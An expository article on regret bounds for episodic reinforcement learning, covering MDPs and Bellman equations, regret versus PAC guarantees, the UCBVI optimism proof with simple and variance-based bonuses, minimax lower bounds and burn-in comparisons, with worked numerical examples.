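# Regret minimisation in episodic reinforcement learning: what the theory guarantees and which assumptions carry it

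## Episodes, value functions and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner interacts with an environment whose rules it does not know, receives rewards that depend on its actions, and adjusts its behaviour in response. In the episodic version, the interaction is divided into rounds of fixed length, called episodes. After each episode, the environment returns to a starting state and the learner tries again, as a program does when it plays one game after another against the same opponent.

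A learner that starts without knowing the environment collects less reward, for a while, than one that knew it from the start, and the sum of these losses is the learner's regret. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, explain why the theory settled on this measure. In classical control the planner has a complete model and only has to optimise, whereas a reinforcement learner must estimate the model while it is already acting, and loses reward as a result. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this loss for every environment of a given size.

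### The environment and the value of a policy

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, the length of one episode. At step h the learner sees the current state s, picks an action a and collects a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1. The next state is s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state, action and step. Rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. An MDP with the same transitions at every step is called time-homogeneous.

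A policy π picks an action for each state and step, possibly at random. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected reward still to come when the learner stands in state s at step h and follows π to the end of the episode. Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The reward to come is the reward now plus the expected value of wherever the learner lands, so

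Qₕ^π(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁^π(s′), summing over s′,

while Vₕ^π(s) = Qₕ^π(s, πₕ(s)), and the value after the last step is zero. These are the Bellman equations for a policy. The optimality version differs in a single place: Vₕ^⋆(s) takes the largest Qₕ^⋆(s,a) over all actions instead of the one that π picks.

A small case is easy to work by hand. A machine is either good or worn, and at each of two steps an operator can run it or service it. Running a good machine earns 1, running a worn one earns 0.4, and servicing earns nothing. A service leaves the machine good with probability 0.9 and worn with probability 0.1, whatever its state before. A good machine that runs stays good half the time; a worn machine that runs stays worn. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards:

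| Step | State | Q of running | Q of servicing | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | worn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | good | 1 + 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.4 = 1.7 | 0.9·1 + 0.1·0.4 = 0.94 | 1.7 |
| 1 | worn | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.9·1 + 0.1·0.4 = 0.94 | 0.94 |

Step 2 is the last step, so running the machine is best in both states. At step 1, servicing a worn machine has a value of 0.94 and running it has a value of 0.8, so servicing is better even though it earns no immediate reward.

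The backward pass works because a single policy attains the optimal value from every state at every step, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) prove in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10^120 deterministic policies, but the pass needs only some 16,000 multiplications, so planning in a known finite MDP is relatively easy.

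### Regret

In episode k the learner plays a policy πₖ, chosen using data from earlier episodes. Its shortfall from the starting state s₁ is Δₖ = V₁^⋆(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁), and regret is the total shortfall over K episodes, Reg(K) = Σ Δₖ for k = 1, …, K. Because these values are expected rewards, bad luck during an episode does not add to that episode's shortfall. Each Δₖ is nonnegative because V₁^⋆(s₁) is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve from s₁.

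A learner that always runs the worn machine loses 0.14 per episode, so its regret grows linearly in K, reaching 140 after 1,000 episodes and 1,400 after 10,000. If a learner switches to servicing after 50 episodes, its regret stays at 7. Good algorithms for unknown MDPs have worst-case regret that grows like √K. If Reg(K) is at most C√K, the average shortfall per episode is at most C/√K, which tends to zero, and halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. The average shortfall tends to zero whenever regret is sublinear, since sublinear means that Reg(K)/K goes to zero.

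The guarantee limits the average loss per episode, so individual episodes can still go badly. A learner that plays the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal one in between, has regret of at most H√K but never stops making gross mistakes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) makes this point with drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can add up to the same regret.

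Regret is also random, because πₖ depends on random outcomes in earlier episodes. An expected-regret bound averages over this randomness. A high-probability bound states that, with probability at least 1−δ, Reg(K) is at most B, where B grows slowly as δ shrinks. A high-probability bound implies an expected-regret bound. When it fails, which happens with probability at most δ, the learner loses at most H in each of K episodes, so expected regret is at most B + δHK. Setting δ = 1/K makes the extra term H but puts a logarithm of K inside B. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) use the same step in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*. To remove the logarithm, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) had to give up the high-probability approach in *Closing the Log Gap*.

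With δ fixed, the conversion can fail. Suppose a learner has a 5% chance of an unlucky start that makes it stop servicing the machine for good. Its regret may be tiny in the other 95% of runs, but its expected regret is at least 0.05 × 0.14 × K, which is linear in K. Dann and colleagues prove in general that a fixed-δ guarantee is compatible with linear expected regret.

### Regret and the search for one good policy

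Regret adds up the loss in value over every episode, but often only the final policy matters. For example, an engineer may train a controller in a simulator, where failures do no harm, and then deploy one policy. The corresponding goal is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm is (ε,δ)-PAC if it stops after some number of episodes and, with probability at least 1−δ, returns a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. The number of episodes it uses is its sample complexity. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives clinical trials as a setting that needs such a guarantee.

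Low regret yields such a policy if starting states come from a fixed distribution. If we pick one of the K policies the learner played uniformly at random, its expected shortfall is the average regret, which is at most C/√K, so K = 36C²/ε² episodes bring it down to ε/6. By Markov's inequality, the chosen policy is then within ε/3 of optimal with probability at least one half. To raise this probability, Zamir and colleagues run the whole procedure from scratch log₂(2/δ) times, rounded up (six times for δ = 5%). They test each candidate for enough episodes to estimate its value to within ε/3, and return the one that tests best. The errors add up to at most ε.

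The reverse does not hold, because the PAC criterion ignores both the reward lost during exploration and any remaining suboptimality up to ε. Suppose an algorithm explores for C/ε² episodes and then always plays the policy it found. Its regret can be H in each exploration episode and up to ε in each later one, for a total of up to HC/ε² + εK. With ε fixed, this is linear in K, which *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still counts as a drawback of the criterion. If K is known in advance, the best ε shrinks as K^(−1/3) and regret grows as K^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for regret that grows as √K. Dann and colleagues show that a PAC guarantee of order 1/ε² alone does not imply a better rate.

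Their version of PAC counts the episodes with a shortfall above ε over an unlimited run, whereas the one above asks for a single output. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) calls the first "PAC-MDP" and the second "best policy identification". The counting version conflicts with regret minimisation, since no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite count at small ε on every problem. This holds even with only two actions. A learner that drops an action for good after finitely many tries has some positive probability of dropping the better one, and from then on it loses a constant amount per episode. To avoid this it must return to every action forever, and each return to a bad one adds to the count.

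Dann and colleagues address this with uniform-PAC, which requires that, with probability 1−δ, a bound on the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε holds for all ε at once. If that number is at most C/ε² for every ε, the n-th largest shortfall is at most √(C/n), since otherwise n episodes would exceed some ε for which the bound allows fewer than n. Summing over n up to K gives regret of at most 2√(CK), which can't be derived this way from a guarantee at a single ε.

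So a low-regret learner can always produce a good policy, and in the worst case it does so about as fast as any method can, but on particular problems it may be very slow. It keeps playing high-reward policies, which may seldom visit the hard-to-reach states that a learner needs to check before it can rule them out. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) gives problems on which a purpose-built method is exponentially faster. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) add in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* that a regret bound tailored to one environment does not convert into a matching sample complexity for it.

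### Why exploration needs a direction

The combination lock is the standard example used to warn against exploring at random. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) trace it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons in 1993. The learner chooses between two actions at each of H steps. The right action moves it on, and the wrong one sends it to a dead state for the rest of the episode. The learner earns a reward of 1 at the last step only if it chose the right action at every step.

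A learner that flips a coin at every step succeeds with probability 2 to the minus H. At H = 10 it needs about 1,000 episodes on average to see its first reward. At H = 50 it needs about 10^15, which would take about 36 million years at one episode per second, and it misses the full reward in every episode before then. The common ε-greedy rule, which plays the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, does not help if the value estimates start at zero, because they stay at zero until the first success and no action looks better than another. Foster and Rakhlin note that in one-step problems the same rule does learn, but slowly, with regret of order K^(2/3).

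A learner that keeps records opens the lock in at most H+1 episodes, or 51 when H = 50. It repeats the actions it knows to be right and tries one at the first step where it is unsure. If it then enters the dead state, or gets no reward at the last step, it knows that action was wrong and the other is right. The learner succeeds this quickly because it deliberately goes to places it has not yet tried, and a regret bound polynomial in H is impossible without some mechanism for doing so.

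### Notation and conversions

Published rates that look alike can differ by powers of H, mostly because papers differ in three conventions. T may be the number of episodes, K, or the total number of steps, KH. S may count the states at one step or at all steps together. Rewards may lie in [0,1] at each step or add up to at most 1 over the episode. Here, S counts the states at one step, rewards lie in [0,1] at each step, transitions may differ between steps, and K is the number of episodes. Rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors, as Õ does.

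| Rate | Meaning of T | As printed | In S, A, H and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, lower bound | KH | √(H²SAT) | √(H³SAK) |
| Domingues and colleagues, lower bound | K | √(H³SAT) | √(H³SAK) |
| Jin and colleagues, Q-learning | KH | √(H³SAT) | √(H⁴SAK) |
| Dann and colleagues, their algorithm UBEV | K | H²√(SAT) | √(H⁴SAK) |
| Simchowitz and Jamieson, time-homogeneous | KH | √(HSAT) | H√(SAK) |

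The second and third rows show the same formula for different quantities. Domingues and colleagues say the Q-learning algorithm matches their lower bound, but the algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of √H when converted to episodes, as Jin and colleagues themselves report.

The bound in the last row must be converted before it can be compared with the others. An algorithm for time-homogeneous MDPs also handles transitions that change with h if the state includes the step number. The state count then becomes SH, and H√(SAK) becomes H√(SH·A·K) = √(H³SAK). With S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and K = 10,000, there are 200 states over all steps, and the bound is about 28,300, compared with a largest possible regret of HK = 100,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is smaller than HK only when K exceeds HSA, which is 800 episodes in this case.

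Dividing rewards by H turns a per-step bound of 1 into an episode total of at most 1. A regret bound proved for episode totals of at most 1 therefore gives a bound for per-step rewards of at most 1 when multiplied by H, so √(HSAK) becomes √(H³SAK). Dividing a per-step result by H does not automatically give a bound for episode totals of at most 1, because that convention allows the whole reward to arrive in a single step, as in the combination lock.

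### The standing assumptions

The classical guarantees rest on six assumptions about the environment and what the learner sees of it.

- The states and actions are finite in number, and few enough for the learner to visit and count each pair.
- The next state depends only on the current state, action and step (the Markov property).
- The learner observes the current state before it acts.
- The transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next, though they may differ between the steps of an episode.
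- Rewards follow a fixed rule, lie in [0,1], and reach the learner at every step for the action it took.
- After H steps the environment returns to a starting state, whatever the learner did.

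## How optimistic planning yields a square-root regret bound

Under these six assumptions, a learner can explore efficiently by planning as if the state-action pairs it has rarely tried were better than its data suggest. If such a pair is good, the learner collects the reward, and if not, the visits yield data that lower the estimate until the learner stops going there. This principle is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) used it to build UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) and proved the first regret bound for episodic MDPs that matches the known lower bound, up to logarithms, once K is large.

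### The algorithm

UCBVI assumes the rewards are known, so the learner only has to learn the transitions. Azar and colleagues say that unknown, random rewards pose no real difficulty. Each episode involves five operations.

1. Count the transitions seen so far. Nₕ(s,a) is the number of earlier episodes in which the learner took action a in state s at step h, and Nₕ(s,a,s′) is the number of those that led to state s′. The ratio P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) = Nₕ(s,a,s′)/Nₕ(s,a) estimates the transition probability.
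2. Compute a bonus for every pair, bₕ(s,a) = 2H√(L/Nₕ(s,a)). Here L = ln(SAHK/δ), and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.
3. Plan backwards from the last step with Q̂ₕ(s,a) = min{H, rₕ(s,a) + bₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)}. V̂ₕ(s) is the largest Q̂ₕ(s,a) over all actions, and V̂ is zero after the last step. A pair without any visits gets Q̂ₕ(s,a) = H.
4. Play the episode greedily, taking the action with the largest Q̂ₕ(s,a) in every state.
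5. Add the H observed transitions to the counts.

The learner plans with the same backward pass as in the machine example, using estimated probabilities and inflated rewards, so each episode takes about as much computation as planning in a known MDP. Azar and colleagues note that the learner can wait to replan until the counts have grown enough, without changing the regret rate.

With S = 20, A = 4, H = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, L is 18.9. The bonus is then 86.9 after one visit, 8.7 after 100 visits and 0.87 after 10,000, shrinking tenfold each time the number of visits grows a hundredfold. The total reward in an episode is at most 10, so the planning step caps the estimates, and a pair keeps the highest possible estimate for at least its first 75 visits. A learner reaches step h once per episode, so 10,000 visits to one pair at one step would take every episode of the run.

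### Why the estimated value is at least the true optimum

The sum PₕV(s,a) = Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′|s,a)V(s′) is the average value of V at the next state after action a in state s, and P̂ₕV(s,a) is the same average under the estimated probabilities. The planning step replaces Pₕ in the Bellman equation with P̂ₕ, and the bonus has to make up for the difference.

The learner does not know the optimal value function Vₕ₊₁^⋆, but it is a fixed function with values between 0 and H. Whenever the learner takes action a in state s at step h, the environment draws the next state s′ from the same distribution, so N visits give N independent draws of Vₕ₊₁^⋆(s′). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of these draws differs from its expected value by more than H√(ln(2/δ′)/(2N)) with probability at most δ′.

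The proof needs this for all HSA combinations of step, state and action at once. It also needs it for every possible count up to K, because the number of visits is itself random and depends on what the learner saw earlier. Setting δ′ = δ/(SAHK) covers all these cases with a total failure probability of δ. The resulting error limit is smaller than the bonus, so with probability at least 1−δ,

|P̂ₕVₕ₊₁^⋆(s,a) − PₕVₕ₊₁^⋆(s,a)| ≤ bₕ(s,a) for every step, state, action and episode.

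Optimism follows by induction from the last step backwards. After the last step both V̂ and V^⋆ are zero. Suppose V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Vₕ₊₁^⋆ in every state. If the cap applies, Q̂ₕ(s,a) equals H, which no true value exceeds. Otherwise,

Q̂ₕ(s,a) − Qₕ^⋆(s,a) = bₕ(s,a) + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s,a) − PₕVₕ₊₁^⋆(s,a)
≥ bₕ(s,a) + P̂ₕVₕ₊₁^⋆(s,a) − PₕVₕ₊₁^⋆(s,a) ≥ 0.

The middle inequality holds because raising the numbers in an average cannot lower it. The last inequality is the error bound. So V̂ₕ is at least Vₕ^⋆ at every step, and in particular V̂₁(s₁) ≥ V₁^⋆(s₁).

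The machine example shows how an overestimate leads the learner to drop a bad action. Suppose every episode starts with a worn machine, K is 100,000 and δ is 0.05, so that the bonus is 16.3/√N. A worn machine that runs always stays worn, so one visit gives an exact estimate of that transition. At step 2 the learner needs no bonus, because it knows the rewards and the episode then ends. The estimate for running at step 1 is therefore 0.8 plus the bonus, while the estimate for servicing is at least its true value of 0.94. The learner can prefer running only while the bonus is at least 0.14, which holds for about the first 13,500 tries. Its total regret is at most about 1,900, compared with 14,000 for a learner that always runs the machine.

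### From regret to a sum of bonuses

Optimism lets the proof replace the unknown optimal value with a number the learner has computed. The shortfall Δₖ is at most V̂₁(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁), the amount by which the plan overrates the policy that the learner then plays. With a = πₖ(s) at step h, the definitions give

V̂ₕ(s) − Vₕ^πₖ(s) ≤ bₕ(s,a) + (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁(s,a) + Pₕ(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁^πₖ)(s,a).

The last part is the same gap one step later, averaged over the true next-state distribution. Applying the inequality at each later step bounds the gap by the expected sum of the bonus and the estimation error (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ over the states and actions of the episode.

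Foster and Rakhlin stress that this expectation follows the learner's own policy, so every large bonus in the sum comes with a visit that reduces it. If the sum followed the optimal policy instead, it could contain large bonuses for pairs that the learner never visits, and these would not shrink. They also point out that the errors add up over the H steps. Without optimism, small errors in the value estimates can degrade the resulting policy exponentially in H.

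The learner's actual path differs from the expected one by chance. These differences have mean zero given the past, and each is at most of order H. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences, therefore bounds their sum over all HK steps by order H√(HK) = √(H³K) with high probability. This noise term does not depend on S or A. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) proves a theorem of the same form for a broad family of optimistic algorithms. It bounds regret by the sum of the bonuses for over- and underestimation, plus noise.

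### Counting visits

The bonus at a visit is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to the same pair at the same step. For a pair with n visits in all, 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, and their visits add up to HK. The sum of the square roots is largest when the learner spreads its visits evenly, so

Σ 1/√N ≤ 2√(HSA · HK) = 2H√(SAK).

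Multiplying by 2H√L bounds the sum of the bonuses by 4H²√(SAKL), which is H²√(SAK) up to constants and logarithms. The bonus is undefined at N = 0, but those visits add at most H each, or H²SA in total.

The regret bound grows like √K because the bonus after n visits to a state-action pair is of order 1/√n, and the sum of the first n bonuses grows like √n. The factor √(SA) appears because each pair has its own series of bonuses, starting at its first visit.

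The constants matter a lot in practice. In the example with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound 4H²√(SAKL) drops below the trivial limit HK only after about 3 million episodes. Until then, the theorem guarantees nothing useful, though the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

### One value function or the whole transition vector

The estimation error (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ still needs a bound. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly because the learner computed V̂ₕ₊₁ from the same episodes as P̂ₕ, so their errors can be correlated.

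One safe solution is to use a bound that holds for every function V at once. The function that makes the error largest takes only the values 0 and H, and there are 2^S such functions. Covering all of them puts ln(2^S), which is proportional to S, under the square root in Hoeffding's inequality. This gives an error bound of order H√(S/N), which is larger than the bonus by a factor of √S. It amounts to bounding the error of the whole transition vector, which has S entries. Belomestny and colleagues use this bound in a short proof for UCBVI and get a regret bound of order H²S√(AK). In the example with 20 states and 10,000 episodes, that is 400,000 before constants, four times the largest possible regret.

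The same factor appears in UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010 for problems without resets. Algorithms of this type keep a set of transition models consistent with the data and play the policy with the highest value in the most favourable of them. Neu and Pike-Burke prove that every such method is equivalent to backward planning with a bonus equal to the most that any model in the set can raise the average next-step value above its estimate. Belomestny and colleagues take the set of all distributions within an ℓ₁ distance of 4√(SL/N) from P̂ₕ. The best model in that set moves half that much probability from the worst next state to the best one, which raises the average by at most 2H√(SL/N), or √S times the UCBVI bonus.

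Azar and colleagues avoid the factor √S by splitting the error into (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)Vₕ₊₁^⋆ and (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁^⋆). The part with V^⋆ is at most the bonus, because V^⋆ does not depend on the data. The other part multiplies two quantities that both shrink as data accumulate, the error in the probabilities and the excess of V̂ over V^⋆. Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, limits the error in a single probability p to about √(2pL/N), plus a term of order L/N. Since a geometric mean is at most an arithmetic mean,

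√(2pL/N) ≤ p/H + HL/(2N).

Summed over next states, p/H contributes 1/H times the average excess at the next step. Each step of the episode can therefore multiply the gap by 1 + 1/H, which over H steps multiplies it by at most e, about 2.72. The terms with 1/N contribute order SH²L/N per visit. Over the whole run they add up to H³S²A times logarithmic factors, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows only like ln n.

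The full bound for the simple bonus is then H²√(SAK) + √(H³K) + H³S²A. The factor S remains in the last term, which barely grows with K. Azar and colleagues work with time-homogeneous transitions and write the leading term as H^(3/2)√(SAK), which is H²√(SAK) in the notation used here.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, rechecked this argument and found that the 2017 paper had left out the factor e. The 2017 paper also understated by a factor of H how many steps the learner needs before the leading term dominates, although its appendix gave the correct number. These corrections change only constants and lower-order terms, so the rate still holds.

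### A bonus that depends on the variance

The simple bonus allows for the worst case, in which the next-step value swings over the full range from 0 to H. Often it varies much less. Bernstein's inequality replaces the range H in the leading term with the standard deviation of Vₕ₊₁^⋆(s′). A variance-based bonus therefore looks like

bₕ(s,a) ≈ √(Var · L/N) + HL/N,

where Var is the variance of the estimated next-step value under P̂ₕ. The learner can compute it from its own counts.

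Optimism is harder to prove with this bonus because the inequality uses the variance of V^⋆, whereas the learner only has the variance of V̂. A higher function can have a lower variance. If V^⋆ is 0 in one next state and 10 in another while V̂ is 10 in both, then V̂ has no variance and the leading part of the bonus vanishes. Azar and colleagues therefore add a correction term that bounds the difference between the two variances. To show that this term suffices, they bound V̂ − V^⋆ at each next state by the regret the learner has accumulated on past visits there. Their algorithm keeps the smaller of the new and previous estimates, so V̂ never rises, and its current excess over V^⋆ at a state is at most the average of its past excesses there.

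The table compares the two bonuses in the example with S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, for a pair whose next-step value has a standard deviation of 1. The constants of the variance-based bonus come from Drago and colleagues, and L is 18.9 throughout.

| Visits | Simple bonus | Variance term | HL/N term | Correction term | Variance-based total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 8.7 | 441 | 20 | 470 |
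| 100 | 8.7 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 2 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

After one visit the variance-based bonus is much larger than the simple bonus, but the cap of 10 means the difference has no effect. After 10,000 visits it is less than half the simple bonus, and most of what remains is the correction. The published constants are so conservative that the correction stays at its maximum until the next states have tens of billions of visits. In the machine example, running a worn machine has only one possible outcome, so its variance term is zero. The learner then stops running the worn machine after about 1,750 tries, compared with 13,500 under the simple bonus.

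### Why the variances add up to at most H²

The improved rate depends on the fact that the variances of the next-step value, summed over the H steps of an episode, total at most H² in expectation. Bounding each step separately would give a total of order H³, because the variance in a single step can be of order H².

Let G be the reward the learner still collects from step h onwards under a policy π. Given the current state, the variance of G has two sources, the uncertainty about which state comes next and the uncertainty that remains once that state is known. The law of total variance makes this exact: the variance of G is the variance of Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) plus the average variance of the reward collected after s′. Applying it again at each later step gives

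expected sum of the next-step variances over the episode = variance of the total reward ≤ H²,

because the total reward lies between 0 and H.

If one fair coin toss at step 1 of a ten-step episode decides whether the nine remaining steps all give a reward of 1 or all give 0, the value after the toss is 9 or 0, with a variance of 20.25. The later steps add no variance because the toss has already settled their rewards. If a separate fair toss before each of those nine steps decides only that step's reward, each toss adds 0.25, for a total of 2.25. A large variance at one step limits how much variance later steps can add.

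The sum of the bonuses now needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ √(Var/N) ≤ √(Σ 1/N) · √(Σ Var).

The sum of 1/N over all visits is at most HSA(1 + ln K), and the variances sum to about H²K. The square root of the product of these sums is √(HSA · H²K) = √(H³SAK), up to logarithms. If we instead bound the sum of the variances by the cruder H³K, the same calculation gives H²√(SAK) again, so the saving of √H comes entirely from the total-variance argument.

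The bonus uses the variance of V̂ under P̂ₕ, however, and the law of total variance concerns V^πₖ under the true transitions. Apart from terms that grow more slowly, the two sums differ by at most about H² times U, where U is the bound on regret that the proof is trying to establish. U then appears on both sides of an inequality,

U ≤ c√(HSA · (H²K + H²U)),

with c a constant times logarithms. Solving for U gives √(H³SAK) plus a term of order H³SA. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment for transitions that differ between steps, arrives at √(H³SAK) + H³S²A. When K is below order H²SA the proof simply uses the trivial limit HK, which is then no larger than H³SA and already fits within the bound.

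If we ignore constants, the leading term in the example falls from about 89,400 to 28,300 at 10,000 episodes. However, the H³S²A term is 1.6 million, and √(H³SAK) exceeds it only when K is greater than H³S³A, which is 32 million episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes this burn-in with a modified optimistic algorithm, and Zamir and colleagues reach their logarithm-free rate by giving up strict optimism.

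The variance-based bonus also works better in simulation. Drago and colleagues ran the algorithms on randomly generated problems with three states, three actions and horizons of 5 and 10. The variance-based bonuses gave far lower regret than the simple bonus, whose regret began to flatten only in the runs of a million episodes. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must go against a current to reach the large reward, they cut the leading part of the variance-based bonus by a factor of √2 and tightened its other terms. This reduced regret by a factor of 1.87, even though both versions have the same rate. The problems are tiny and RiverSwim had only four runs, but the results agree with the theory that an unnecessarily large bonus adds regret by making the learner repeat bad actions more often than it needs to.

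### What each step of the proof assumes

Each standing assumption supports a particular step of the proof. If the transitions change after 5,000 episodes, P̂ₕ averages over the old and new probabilities while the bonus keeps shrinking, so V̂ can fall below V^⋆ and stay there. If there are so many states that the learner never visits the same one twice, every count stays at zero and every estimate stays at H. If one mistake can leave the learner in a bad state permanently, the loss from that mistake is no longer bounded by H.

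| Step of the proof | What it gives | Assumption it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over past visits are close to their true means | An error on V^⋆ of at most bₕ(s,a) | Transition probabilities stay the same across episodes, and by the Markov property repeated visits to a pair are independent draws |
| Backward planning with bonuses | V̂ is at least V^⋆ at every step | Markov property; the learner observes the state, so it can count visits to it |
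| Unrolling the gap along the learner's own path | Regret of at most the sum of bonuses and estimation errors, plus noise | Markov property; the learner observes the state before it acts |
| Replacing the expected path with the actual one | Noise of order √(H³K) | Rewards in [0,1] and H steps, so no value exceeds H |
| Counting visits | Σ 1/√N is at most 2H√(SAK) | Finitely many state-action pairs, few enough to visit repeatedly |
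| Adding up the variances | At most H² per episode in expectation | Markov property; a total reward of at most H |
| Limiting the loss when K is small or the error limits fail | At most H per episode, HK in total | Rewards in [0,1]; a reset after H steps, whatever the learner did |
| Estimating the rewards, if they are unknown | An additional bonus of order 1/√N | A fixed reward rule; the learner sees the reward of each action it takes |

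## The best possible worst-case rate when states are finite

The variance-based version of UCBVI has regret of order √(H³SAK) once K is large. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Proofs of such lower bounds use a family of problems that look almost the same to any learner but have different optimal policies. Jin and colleagues sketched a proof in 2018 for transitions that differ between steps, and Domingues and colleagues gave the first complete one.

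### A family of nearly identical problems

In this construction, the learner starts each episode in a waiting state. During roughly the first third of the episode, it can stay there or leave at any step. Leaving takes it to the root of a tree of states. Within the tree, each action leads with certainty to a different branch, until the learner reaches a leaf. From a leaf, every action leads to a good state or a bad state, each with probability 1/2, and the learner stays there until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step in the last part of the episode, and no other state gives any reward. Rewards start only after the latest possible arrival, so leaving early earns nothing extra.

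A single combination of step, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε instead. The optimal policy leaves the waiting state in time to reach that leaf at that step, then takes that action. The learner can't identify this combination from the waiting state or the tree, so it has to try the possible combinations.

With 18 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, the tree has 15 states, of which 8 are leaves. The learner chooses among 4 departure times, 8 leaves and 2 actions, which gives 64 combinations, and the good state gives reward in the last 4 steps. In general there are about H/3 departure times and at least S/4 leaves, so the number of combinations M is at least HSA/12. The good state gives reward for at least H/3 steps.

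The problem therefore behaves like a multi-armed bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of M actions, except that the payoffs here are of size H. To tell a probability of 1/2 + ε from 1/2, a learner needs about 1/ε² tries. If it spreads K episodes over M combinations, each gets K/M tries, which is too few to detect an ε of about √(M/K). The learner then misses the better combination in a constant fraction of episodes and loses about εH each time. Its regret is of order

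K · √(M/K) · H = H√(MK) = H√(HSA·K) = √(H³SAK).

The proof makes this exact by comparing each problem with a reference problem in which every combination has probability 1/2. Let Nᵢ be the number of episodes in which the learner tries combination i. Write E₀ for expected values in the reference problem and Eᵢ for expected values in the problem where i is the better combination. The two problems differ only when the learner tries i, so a learner that seldom tries i collects little evidence of which one it faces. Pinsker's inequality, which turns a limit on the evidence into a limit on how much behaviour can differ, gives

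Eᵢ[Nᵢ]/K ≤ E₀[Nᵢ]/K + √2 · ε · √E₀[Nᵢ].

The values E₀[Nᵢ] add up to K because the learner tries one combination per episode. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand sides therefore add up to at most 1 + √2·ε·√(MK). Averaged over the M problems, the learner picks the better combination in at most a fraction 1/M + √2·ε·√(K/M) of episodes. With ε = √(M/K)/(2√2), this bound is 1/M + 1/2, so the learner picks a worse combination and incurs regret in at least a fraction 1/2 − 1/M of episodes. Domingues and colleagues substitute the counts and conclude that for K ≥ HSA every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(H³SAK)/(48√6) on some problem in the family.

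The hard problem depends on K, because ε shrinks as K grows. The theorem therefore does not imply that regret grows like √K on any one fixed problem, where an algorithm may do much better. The factor HSA also depends on the transitions differing between steps. In a time-homogeneous MDP the departure time cannot matter in this way, so the construction drops the waiting state, which leaves about SA combinations and a bound of order H√(SAK). The tree must also fit into the episode. If S is larger than about A^(H/3), the proof can use only part of the states, and A^(H/3−2) replaces S.

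When K is below HSA, there are fewer episodes than combinations of step, state and action, and the lower bound is of order HK, the largest regret any learner can have. The full lower bound is therefore of order min{√(H³SAK), HK}.

### Burn-in

UCBVI's bound matches the lower bound only after a burn-in of H³S³A episodes, when its leading term exceeds the extra term H³S²A. Later algorithms kept the leading term and changed the extra one. Like a comparison in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, the table ignores constants and logarithms. It adds the burn-in for 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

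| Algorithm | Extra term | Burn-in | Example (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | H³S²A | H³S³A | 4 × 10⁷ |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | H^(33/4)S²A^(3/2)K^(1/4) | H²⁷S⁶A⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| MVP, original version (2021) | H²S²A | HS³A | 4 × 10⁵ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | H⁴SA | H⁵SA | 10⁷ |
| MVP, modified version | none | none | none |

All of these algorithms have the same rate as K goes to infinity, but one of them would need 10³⁷ episodes to reach it. UCB-Advantage and UCBMQ are forms of Q-learning, which stores no transition probabilities. UCBMQ's burn-in of H⁵SA episodes is linear in S but grows quickly with H, while the original MVP's burn-in of HS³A is linear in H but grows quickly with S. Before the modified MVP, no algorithm was proved to achieve the optimal rate for K between HSA and the smaller of these two burn-ins.

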